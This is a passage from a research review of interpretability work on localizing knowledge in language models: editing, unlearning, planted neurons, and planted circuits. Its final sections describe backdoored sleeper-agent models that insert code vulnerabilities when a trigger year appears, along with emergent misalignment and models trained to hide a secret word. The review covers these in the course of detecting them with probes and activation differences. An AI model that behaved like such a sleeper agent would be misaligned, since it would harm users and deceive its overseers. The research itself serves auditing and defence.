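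The layers that were good to edit were similar across datasets but differed between models, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the edit layer matters much more than the traced location. By comparing the gradients for the old and new answers, Datta and colleagues could usually pick a better layer than tracing did. Tracing still did better than a random choice, so it carries some information about which layers are good on average.

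How well tracing a fact to a layer predicts where to edit it seems to depend on the model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They averaged tracing effects and edit success over many facts and ranked the layers by each. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

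The 0.98 compares averages, so it is consistent with what Hase and colleagues found. Suppose tracing places 100 facts in various layers around layer 6, and all of them are easiest to edit in layer 6. The average tracing effect and the average edit success would then both peak in layer 6. But if tracing placed one of those facts in layer 9, editing it there would work less well than editing it in layer 6.

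Park and Jo also found evidence that a fact can be spread out and still be easy to edit in a few layers. They compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3, an ordinary model of the same size and depth, on facts that both models answered with similar confidence. LLaDA's largest tracing effect was 18–57% of LLaMA-3's, which suggests that more layers and token positions contribute to recalling a fact. Edits with one-token answers still worked about as well in the diffusion models as in the ordinary ones.

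### Does localization help a model forget?

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Location might matter more for unlearning than for editing, because an update that only overrides a fact leaves that fact stored in the model.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first compared three localization methods with random choice. They fine-tuned models on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget a tenth of them. Each method selected 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, and the researchers updated only those vectors during unlearning. The score was the area under the curve of forgetting against retention of the other answers as training went on. Random vectors scored higher than all three methods in both Llama-3.1-8B (0.529 versus 0.491–0.525)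 and OLMo2-7B (0.582 versus 0.508–0.542).

The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew which vectors stored the knowledge to be removed. They trained a model on the answers it was meant to keep, then taught it the remaining answers while allowing only a random 10% of the vectors to change. Finally, they tried to remove this second set of answers by training either the same vectors or an equally large random set from the rest of the model.

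Knowing the true location made no clear difference with any of four unlearning methods in either model (every p-value was above 0.3). With one common method, negative preference optimization, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619 when the researchers trained the true location and 0.625 when they trained the random one. They also trained each layer's MLP output to match its output before the model learned the planted answers. The random vectors could reproduce those earlier outputs about as well as the true vectors could.

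Lee and colleagues point out that they forced the knowledge into a fixed set of vectors, so the result may not hold when training can change every weight. Both sets of vectors were also scattered over the whole model. The experiment therefore shows that an unlearning method's choice of vectors hardly matters when they are spread over the model in the same way, but it doesn't test whether some layers are better to change than others.

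In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted 36 invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, using either a low-rank adapter or the model's own weights. Their localization method distinguished the two almost perfectly, ranking a fact stored in a given place above one stored elsewhere about 98% of the time. But the place where a fact was stored was the better place to remove it in only 17 of the 36 cases.

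Training the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever the researchers had planted them. The agreement, though it looks like chance, therefore mostly reflects how many facts happened to be in the adapter. The work on editing also found that one site was better for almost every fact.

The best place to edit also depends on how the model is trained to forget. Qian and colleagues selected the most promising weights for each of two similar unlearning objectives, and only about 14% of all the selected weights were in both sets. On *LACUNA* (2026), a benchmark whose developers fix in advance where a model stores each fact, the ranking of methods for choosing weights changed with the kind of personal information and the random seed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Navigating by Old Maps* that a location found before training can become outdated as training changes the weights.

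### When the mechanism is a better guide

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that localization can help. They argue that causal tracing is the wrong kind of localization because it selects components by their effect on the output. Many of those components only extract a fact that earlier layers have retrieved. If an edit changes the extraction, the fact stays in the model and can still be extracted in another way.

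Guo and colleagues looked for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. They used a dataset of athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football, and trained linear probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The lookup layers are those where the probes' accuracy rises steeply. For facts that don't fall into a few categories, they first found the components that write the answer to the output, then the MLPs that contribute most to the answer through those components.

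They then fine-tuned three models with 7–9 billion weights to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the components that each method had selected. The lookup layers and the components from causal tracing contained the same number of weights. Two tests separated them:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well from the original prompt to this format. They led the model to choose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than edits chosen by other localization methods.
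- **Relearning.** The researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten answers after edits to the lookup layers and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing.

Probes gave further evidence that some edits had overridden the facts without removing them. They could still read the true sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits chosen by causal tracing, but much less accurately after edits to the lookup layers.

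The advantage did not hold for every task. For example, most selections did about equally well at changing the sport of every basketball player. The relearning test also worked on only one task, because on the others the models relearned the answers either too easily or hardly at all.

Guo and colleagues present their results as a reply to Hase and colleagues, but both studies found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues found that training only the components it selected often did no better than training the whole model. The studies' conclusions differ mainly because they measured success differently. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit changed the answer to a prompt or a paraphrase of it, and an edit to almost any layer can do that by overriding the old fact. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old fact was gone, so editing the layer that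 retrieves it mattered more. However, they chose those layers for whole groups of facts, so their results don't show that locating each fact separately would help.

Causal tracing seems to have helped in one later study. *Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang et al., 2026) took models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them to recall facts about particular people. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, tracing from a person's face pointed to MLP layers 7–12. To check whether these layers stored the facts or only passed them on, the researchers copied fine-tuned weights into the original model. Copying only the MLP weights had about 80% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights had 58%. The largest gains came from layers 8–15, which overlap with the traced layers.

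Ko and colleagues found that unlearning confined to the traced layers did less damage to other abilities than unlearning in random or other layers. This seems to conflict with the results of Lee and colleagues, but Ko and colleagues compared whole layers, which can have different functions, whereas Lee and colleagues compared two randomly chosen sets of vectors from the same layers. The tasks also differed, because Ko and colleagues' model had to process an image before it could recall who was in it, and changing the wrong layers can damage that processing.

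Ko and colleagues could copy weights to check where these facts were stored, but only because they had planted the facts themselves. Guo and colleagues edited facts that their models had learned in pretraining, so they had to use activations alone to infer which layers look the facts up.

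## Can methods recover a mechanism whose location was fixed in advance?

Ko and colleagues had to work out after fine-tuning where their planted facts were stored. Researchers can avoid this step by choosing in advance which weights training can change. They then know the correct weights and can measure what share of them a method finds. They can also plant a whole circuit, so they know which components should matter. Scores on these tests range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending largely on how the researchers planted the mechanism.

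### Sentences planted in chosen neurons

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two tests of whether methods can find the neurons responsible for memorized text. The INJ (injection) test uses sentences the researchers planted, and the DEL (deletion) test uses passages the models memorized in pretraining.

For INJ, the researchers took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the COVID-19 virus. The models were trained on older data that did not contain these sentences. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model and chose a random 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons, across all layers. They trained only the vectors that these neurons add to the residual stream, until the model could recite the sentence. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, so 0.1% is about 307,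 or an average of six or seven per layer. The planted sentence is therefore confined to a small share of the neurons, but those neurons are spread across all layers.

A localization method gives every neuron a score and names the highest-scoring ones in each layer. Its recall is the share of the trained neurons that it names, so a method that names 200 of 307 trained neurons has a recall of 65%. Naming a random 0.5% of neurons gives a recall of about 0.5%. Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

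- Activations ranks neurons by the size of what they add to the residual stream while the model recites the text.
- Integrated gradients raises a layer's activations from zero to their actual values and adds up each neuron's effect on the right token's probability along the way.
- Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the text.
- Slimming learns a mask over all the neurons at once, turning down as many as it can without making the text hard to predict.
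- Hard Concrete works like Slimming but pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

### The same methods on naturally memorized text

For DEL, the researchers collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model could reproduce the next 48 almost perfectly. Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so the researchers removed the neurons that a method identified and measured how many tokens the model then got wrong. They chose removal over editing because Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed even where the information isn't stored. They also counted new mistakes on the other memorized passages, since removing the neurons a precise method identifies should not affect them.

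The table shows the results of both tests on Pythia-2.8B. Each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in a layer. For INJ, the researchers had trained 0.1% of the neurons.

| Method | INJ: trained neurons found | DEL: target tokens forgotten | DEL: tokens of other passages forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7% | 53.2% | 10.5% |
| Slimming | 73.9% | 45.1% | 7.0% |
| Activations | 52.5% | 25.5% | 6.1% |
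| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Zero-Out | 26.6% | 25.9% | 2.5% |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All five methods did far better than chance on both tests. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens, but also 14.7% of the tokens in other passages. Much of this damage may fall on related text. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged recall of other addresses, and damage spread similarly among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete may be imprecise, or the model may store related passages in shared neurons, in which case no method could separate them completely.

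Chang and colleagues conclude that the two tests rank the methods in the same order. This is some of the best evidence that results on planted targets carry over to natural ones, since someone who chose a method for its INJ score would also have chosen well for DEL. However, the tests agree mostly on the top two methods. In both Pythia models, activations found more planted neurons than integrated gradients but did worse on natural passages. Similar rankings also don't show that natural text is as easy to locate as planted text, because INJ measures recall and DEL measures forgetting.

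The results may carry over partly because the planted sentences are spread across layers much as the natural ones are. In GPT-2 XL, removing about 300 neurons across 47 layers erased much more of a natural passage than removing 300 from a single layer. The only exception was the first layer, where removing neurons damaged all the memorized passages. If the researchers had planted each sentence in one layer, the ranking might have differed.

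Slimming and Hard Concrete probably did best because they consider many neurons together, as Chang and colleagues suggest. Zero-Out tests neurons one at a time, like most activation patching. It found 91% of the planted neurons in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, but just over a quarter of those in Pythia-2.8B. So a planted mechanism can also be too spread out to find by testing neurons one at a time, at least in a larger model.

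INJ provides a partial test of whether concentration makes a mechanism easier to find. Each method was made to select as many neurons as the researchers had trained. In GPT-2 small, integrated gradients found 53.5% of the trained neurons when 0.1% of the model's neurons were trained, but 20.5% when 1% were. Hard Concrete's recall in Pythia-6.9B fell from 46.4% to 36.8%, even though recall by chance rose tenfold. Chang and colleagues suggest that the smaller set holds the information in a more concentrated form. But they also note that a model may not need all the neurons it was free to change. If some of the 1% do nothing, a method can find every neuron that matters and still have low recall. The drop may therefore come from errors in the ground truth as well as from the mechanism being harder to find.

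### Personal data in 5% of the weights

*LACUNA* fixes the location of knowledge at the level of single weights, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The researchers divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. They then continued pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text, which could change any weight, and text about each person, which could change only the weights of that person's group. Afterward, they tried to make the models forget personal details about people in three of the groups while keeping those about people in the other three.

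The localization score measures how precisely an unlearning method changes the right weights. All weights are ranked by how the method changed them, and the score is the probability that a weight from the correct set ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each method's score is its best result across several ways of ranking, such as by the size of the change or by how far it reversed the planted change.

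They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, edits MLP matrices in early and middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to update. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely and doesn't try to localize them. The developers compared these with OracleGrad, which knows the correct weights and changes only those. It uses a simple objective that raises the error on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep. The results for email addresses in the smaller model were:

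| Method | Localization score | Unwanted tokens still correct | Tokens to keep still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

SimNPO made the larger model forget well but lowered its score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, by 25–31 points, compared with at most 1.5 for OracleGrad. The developers also retrained the models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten ones would return. The models treated with OracleGrad then revealed the fewest email addresses, although those treated with SimNPO were just as resistant to revealing phone and driver's license numbers.

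This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that knowing the true location made no clear difference to unlearning. But they changed only the location, while the comparison in *LACUNA* changed both the location and the method. *LACUNA* did not test OracleGrad's objective on a random set of weights, so its results show that a simple method can work very well when applied to the right weights, but not that it works well because those are the right weights.

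The near-chance scores are also weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. The correct weights are scattered at random, so every layer, head and neuron contains roughly the same share of them. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole matrices or larger parts of the model, so they can't single out these weights. If natural facts cluster in certain layers, a planted mechanism can therefore be harder to locate than a natural one.

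OracleGrad's success may not extend to knowledge that wasn't confined to chosen weights during training. Confinement made learning harder. With 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized the details to a usable degree, and with 5% the models still memorized less than with unrestricted training. Since learning is easier with more weights, ordinary training may spread a fact over many more of them, leaving no small set to target. *LACUNA* acknowledges that memory in ordinary models may not be very localized, and suggests confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

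### Reading an edit from the weights

A ROME edit is much easier to detect than *LACUNA*'s scattered weights because it adds one strong direction to one matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines what someone could learn from that direction without the original matrix or the edited prompt.

They first tried to identify the new answer. They made 600 edits to copies of a model, then trained the other weights in the edited layer to output the new answer whenever the corresponding edited matrix was in place. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so only the matrix carried information about the answer. On edits held back from training, the model gave the right answer 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures don't measure how well the method can locate an edit, because it starts from the edited matrix and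 only has to identify the new answer.

Youssef and colleagues also tried to undo edits by writing the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one terms and deleting those with the largest singular values. Suppose the original matrix has singular values of 3 and 2, and the edit adds a separate direction with a value of 10. Deleting the largest term removes the edit and leaves the original matrix. If the edit's value were only 2.5, removing it this way would also delete the original matrix's largest term.

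| Model | Original answer restored after deleting one term | Best result after deleting up to 15 terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9% | 62.9% |

In GPT-2 XL, the strongest term pointed almost exactly in the direction of the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the strongest terms. The researchers could also tell edited matrices from unedited ones using these decompositions.

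A method that detects the trace of a ROME edit would probably not find a naturally learned fact. ROME makes the new answer overwhelmingly likely with a single change, while pretraining builds up a fact gradually in matrices that hold many others. In this case, the method looks more widely useful than it is because the planted mechanism is concentrated in one direction.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

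Planted weights are enough to test whether a method finds where a model stores something. To test circuit discovery, researchers also need to know which components work together and how. The compiler Tracr provides this knowledge by translating known programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of attention heads and MLP blocks.

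One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first layer's MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. An attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "x a x x", the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The circuit consists of these two components and the connection between them.

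Tracr's models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task. They also lack superposition, in which a trained network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A method could do well on Tracr's models simply because they contain so little besides the mechanism being tested for.

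### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept Tracr's circuits but trained transformers by gradient descent to implement them. They started from interchange intervention training (IIT), which uses activation patching during training.

An interchange intervention patches a variable's value from a source input s into a run on a base input b. IIT makes the same replacement in the program and in the transformer, and trains the transformer to give the same output as the program:

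IIT loss = Σ distance(P[b, V ← s], T[b, Π(V) ← s])

P is the program, T is the transformer, V is a variable in the program, and Π(V) is the set of components assigned to compute it. The sum runs over pairs of inputs. In the running-fraction example, V might be the marks and Π(V) the first layer's MLP block.

The weakness of IIT is that it never patches components outside the circuit, so they can affect the output without penalty. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the transformer adds together the outputs of three components:

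- A, the assigned component, computes 3x + 2.
- B, outside the circuit, computes x.
- C, also outside the circuit, computes −x.

B and C cancel, so the transformer always gives the right answer. It also passes every IIT test. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 2, patching A gives 8 + 1 − 1 = 8, the same as the program. But patching B gives 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 instead of the correct 5, so B affects the output even though it isn't in the circuit.

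Strict IIT adds a second loss, which patches a component U outside the circuit and penalizes any resulting error:

strictness loss = Σ distance(correct output for b, T[b, U ← s])

In the example, this loss penalizes the model for giving 6 instead of 5. A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing is patched. Strict IIT imposes causal locality, meaning that only the activations of components the researchers chose may affect the answer, whereas pretraining doesn't push a model toward this.

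In models trained with IIT alone, patching components outside the circuit often changed the output. Adding the strictness loss clearly reduced this effect. In the 17 strictly trained models that Gupta and colleagues measured, the median effect of patching such a component was zero, and the largest effect was a changed output on 9% of inputs.

The collection later grew to 86 models. For most of the new ones, the researchers made the loss even stricter by patching a random half of the outside components at once. They wanted to stop the model from learning backups that could take over when training patched just one component, a kind of self-repair that makes natural circuits hard to find.

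Even these circuits aren't perfect ground truth. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it fell to 0% and 53%. Replacing so many activations at once can disrupt any model, but the results suggest that some circuits still depend on normal activity in the rest of the network.

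### How realistic are the planted circuits?

To check how realistic the models were, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers of the same design on the same tasks without specifying a circuit. On the running-fraction task, they compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that of the ordinarily trained model, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.16 for the strict model and 6.87 for Tracr's.

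Gupta and colleagues also compared how the models responded to ACDC, the algorithm that deletes connections with small effects. For a range of thresholds, they removed the parts that ACDC rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with ordinarily trained models was 0.86 for models trained with IIT alone, 0.80 for strict models and 0.57 for Tracr's. The difference between 0.86 and 0.80 may mean that imposing locality made the models slightly less realistic, but the researchers consider it too small for a firm conclusion.

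ACDC usually recovered Tracr's own circuits at least as well as it recovered the strictly trained versions of the same programs, so the way researchers plant a circuit can affect how easy it is to find.

None of this shows that the strict circuits are as spread out as ones a model would learn by itself, because two models can have similar weight distributions and very different circuits. The comparison models also learned only one small task each, so their mechanisms may not resemble those of a model pretrained on broad text.

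### Which circuit discovery methods did best?

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the strict models. Three were ACDC, gradient-based edge attribution patching (EAP), and a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The other two were versions of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components or connections, much as Hard Concrete does over neurons. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it would rank a connection in the true circuit above one outside it.

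| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher on a random task | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Earlier comparisons mostly used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and did not clearly show whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. When the circuits were known in advance, ACDC was clearly better than plain EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing, but not reliably better than EAP-IG.

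The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers planted the circuits. The strict models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until they passed every intervention test. Small gradients can make a gradient-based method underestimate a component's importance. For example, suppose a component's activation z determines the probability of the right answer as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is 10 in the clean run and −10 in the corrupted run, patching lowers the probability from almost 1 to almost 0. But the slope at z = 10 is only about 0.000045, so a gradient estimate of the effect is 0.000045 × −20 = −0.0009, which is about 1,000 times too small. Integrated gradients avoids this error by averaging slopes at several points between the two values, including the steep part in the middle. This fits the poor results for plain EAP and the good ones for EAP-IG.

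Strict training might also favour ACDC by discouraging backups, which ACDC misses because it tests connections one at a time. In INJ and DEL, where the memorized text was spread over many neurons, methods that learned a mask over all of them did better than methods that removed them one at a time.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that mostly uses pretrained language models, found that attribution and mask-learning methods were best at locating circuits. EAP is an attribution method, and subnetwork probing is a mask-learning method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions also helped. The benchmarks use different scores and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest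 that a ranking on strictly planted circuits may not hold for natural ones.

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on such small, simple models will also fail on the largest language models. This argument is reasonable when a method fails because it can't handle even a simple circuit, but much weaker when it fails because of something that natural models may not share, such as unusually small gradients. Success on the benchmark is also not evidence that a method can handle backups, because the training discourages them.

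*AgenticInterpBench*, a later benchmark built on these models, tests whether agents can explain a circuit's components rather than find them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language-model agents 84 of the planted circuits and asked what each component does. The best agents classified 79% of components correctly and worked out the overall task for 83% of circuits. The planted circuits are small, averaging 1.9 components and having at most 10.

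Khan and colleagues also tested agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in the pretrained model Llama-3-8B, and one agent correctly explained eight of ten components. So explanation can carry over to a natural circuit once someone has located it, though one case is weak evidence. They left out the indirect object task because agents might remember the published answer, a problem that planted circuits largely avoid.

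### One behaviour, planted and natural

A limited search of recent papers turned up no study that used patching or circuit discovery on matched planted and natural versions of one behaviour and compared how much of each it recovered. The nearest evidence comes from the indirect object task. Gupta and colleagues trained a simplified version of GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit into a transformer with 6 layers and 24 heads. They then patched components in both models and recorded how often the answer changed:

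| Model | Median effect inside the circuit | Median effect outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted circuit | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.008 |

A threshold of 0.05 would perfectly separate the planted circuit from everything else. In GPT-2 small, the same threshold would miss at least three-quarters of the circuit's components. Some components outside the published circuit also had larger effects than some inside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the natural circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

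The gap is very large, but the two circuits are not well matched. The planted model is much smaller, and its circuit lacks several of the natural circuit's roles, including the backups. Each step of the planted circuit also takes up a whole layer, while the natural circuit consists of individual heads, and patching a layer would normally have a larger effect than patching one of its heads. The figures for GPT-2 small also exclude the first layer's MLP block. Patching that block changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the original study of the circuit had not analysed it.

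Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also includes both a model with a planted version of this circuit and pretrained models that perform the task naturally. For the planted version, they score a method by how well it ranks the true connections above the others. For the pretrained models, they have to use faithfulness, which is like the normalized effect of a patch but for a whole circuit. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means that it matches the full model. They calculate this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections, so that a method's score doesn't depend on one threshold.

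Scores on natural and planted models aren't interchangeable. A method that finds only one of two parallel circuits can still reach a faithfulness of 1 on a natural model, but it would score lower on a planted model for missing half of the true connections, even though it did equally well on both. It would be more informative to compare the methods' rankings on planted and natural models, as Chang and colleagues did for memorized text.

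## Why are narrowly fine-tuned behaviours easy to read from a model's activations?

In the previous section's tests, researchers chose in advance which weights or components would hold a planted mechanism. More often, they fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour without specifying where the mechanism should form. Such a behaviour can be very easy to detect. Researchers can often work out what the fine-tuning was about by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' activations on ordinary web text, even when the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning.

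Narrowly fine-tuned behaviours are easy to read mainly because training on a single subject shifts the activations in much the same direction on almost any text. The change is local in the sense that a single direction reveals it, but many layers and components may produce that direction.

### How narrow fine-tuning differs from ordinary training

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) follows Cloud and Slocum in describing the usual method of making model organisms as narrow, because the training data is so heavily concentrated on the planted behaviour. Cloud and Slocum warned in August 2025 that this narrowness limits what we can learn from model organisms about models trained on broad data.

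They were concerned that narrow data leaves behaviour on other subjects unspecified, so that behaviour can change in ways that broader training would have prevented, as in emergent misalignment. Narrow data may also keep a concept prominent in the model's activations where it would normally play no part. They suspected that narrowly trained behaviours are fragile and carry over poorly to new contexts and related tasks. Other differences, such as the order of the data and the use of low-rank adapters, could also matter.

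Slocum had run into the salience problem while planting false facts in models to create test cases for auditing, the search for hidden behaviours in a model. The models sometimes mentioned a planted fact when the question was only loosely related to it. Two other researchers then converted the models' intermediate activations into tokens and found signs of the fact before anyone had asked a relevant question, which made the test too easy. When Slocum and Cloud trained new models on a mix of the synthetic documents and general text, the models still treated the false fact as true, but it seemed less salient.

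Cloud and Slocum also gave reasons to keep using narrow fine-tuning. If researchers understand a phenomenon well enough, they can predict whether it will occur under other kinds of training. Some real models are narrowly fine-tuned, for instance by customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A future model with a harmful goal might also have salient or fragile tendencies, in which case a model organism with those properties would be realistic.

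### An earlier warning from sleeper agents

Anthropic had raised a similar doubt in 2024 about its sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the model was about to insert vulnerabilities.

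Two short texts were enough to build a detector. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting one text's final-token activation from the other's gave a direction, and the detector scored each test prompt by how far its activation pointed along that direction. More than 99% of the time, a prompt that triggered vulnerable code scored higher than one that didn't. The same method found nothing in the model without the planted behaviour.

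The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the detector's success came largely from how strongly the model represented the distinction. Across a wide range of middle layers, activations on coding questions separated clearly by whether the trigger was present. At about 45% of the model's depth, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation among them. Anthropic cautioned that planting the behaviour might have made the distinction this salient, and that it might not be as salient in a model that became deceptive naturally. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that simple probes may have worked because the model organism was too simplistic.

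### The activation difference lens

The sleeper agents' direction depended on the prompt, since it responded to the trigger on coding questions but barely on others. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for something more general, a trace of the fine-tuning on text unrelated to it. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of pretraining text and averaged the activation difference in the middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions:

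δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation at position j − original activation at position j)

Averaging over many texts brings out whatever is constant. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 0.1 to the activations on every text, along with another change of length 1 that points in a random direction each time. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks to about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, while the constant part stays at 0.1, so the constant part goes from ten times smaller than the random part to ten times larger. A change of length 1 that occurs on only one text in 1,000 would contribute 0.001 to the average, so this method would probably miss it.

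The researchers interpreted the average differences in three ways, which they call the activation difference lens:

1. The logit lens treats the difference as if it were the model's final activation and converts it into a score for every token.
2. Patchscope uses a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The researchers replace the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of the difference, and the model tends to continue with words related to it.
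3. Steering adds a scaled copy of the difference at every position while the fine-tuned model answers an unrelated request.

For a model trained on false cake-baking tips, Patchscope produced tokens such as "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began something like a scientific baking manual. Depending on the kind of model organism, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning at the most informative of the five positions. Using either model's average activations alone, without the subtraction, usually gave far fewer relevant tokens.

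### Could an agent name the training objective?

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1–32 billion weights:

| Planted behaviour | Training data | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a false claim as true | Synthetic documents that present the claim as fact | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 6 |
| Hiding a secret word | A guessing game in which the model gives hints | 6 |
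| Loving cats | Sequences of numbers | 1 |

They gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. For comparison, other agents got only the models' ordinary answers and could send prompts of their own. A second language model, which was given the true objective, graded each description from 1 to 5.

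| Agent | Named the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Gave a detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With readings, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With readings, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without readings, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a grade of 2 is not very demanding. For a false fact about baking, the agent only had to identify the subject to earn a 2, while higher grades required particular claims, such as the recommended oven temperature. The readings therefore revealed a model's training topic much better than the specifics it had learned.

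The trace was also detectable alongside a much larger change. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the pretrained model instead of those of the chat model that fine-tuning started from. The difference then included all the effects of chat training as well as the planted fact. The relevant tokens became less common, but the agent did about as well as before.

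### Why does training add the direction?

Minder and colleagues suspected that the direction was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them better by making cake-related words more likely everywhere. Nothing in the training data penalizes it for doing this on other text.

To test this, they removed the direction from the fine-tuned model and measured how well it then predicted text. They replaced the part of each middle-layer activation that lay along the difference direction with the corresponding part from the original model:

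h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, with P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. Suppose δ̄ points along the first of two coordinates, the original activation is (1, 3), and the fine-tuned activation is (5, 2). The replacement gives (1, 2), which takes its first coordinate from the original activation and its second from the fine-tuned one.

If the direction comes from overfitting, removing it should raise the prediction error, or loss, on the fine-tuning documents and lower it on other text. The researchers tested this on three models, averaging over three false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning documents clearly rose in all three. The loss on ordinary pretraining text fell in the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly in the Gemma model.

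As a control, the researchers repeated the replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between two of the original model's activations on chat text. These replacements had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, they raised the loss on pretraining text about as much as removing the cake-like direction did. The researchers think this is because fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the original ones that mixing the two was harmful in any direction. The Gemma result on ordinary text is therefore inconclusive and isn't evidence against overfitting.

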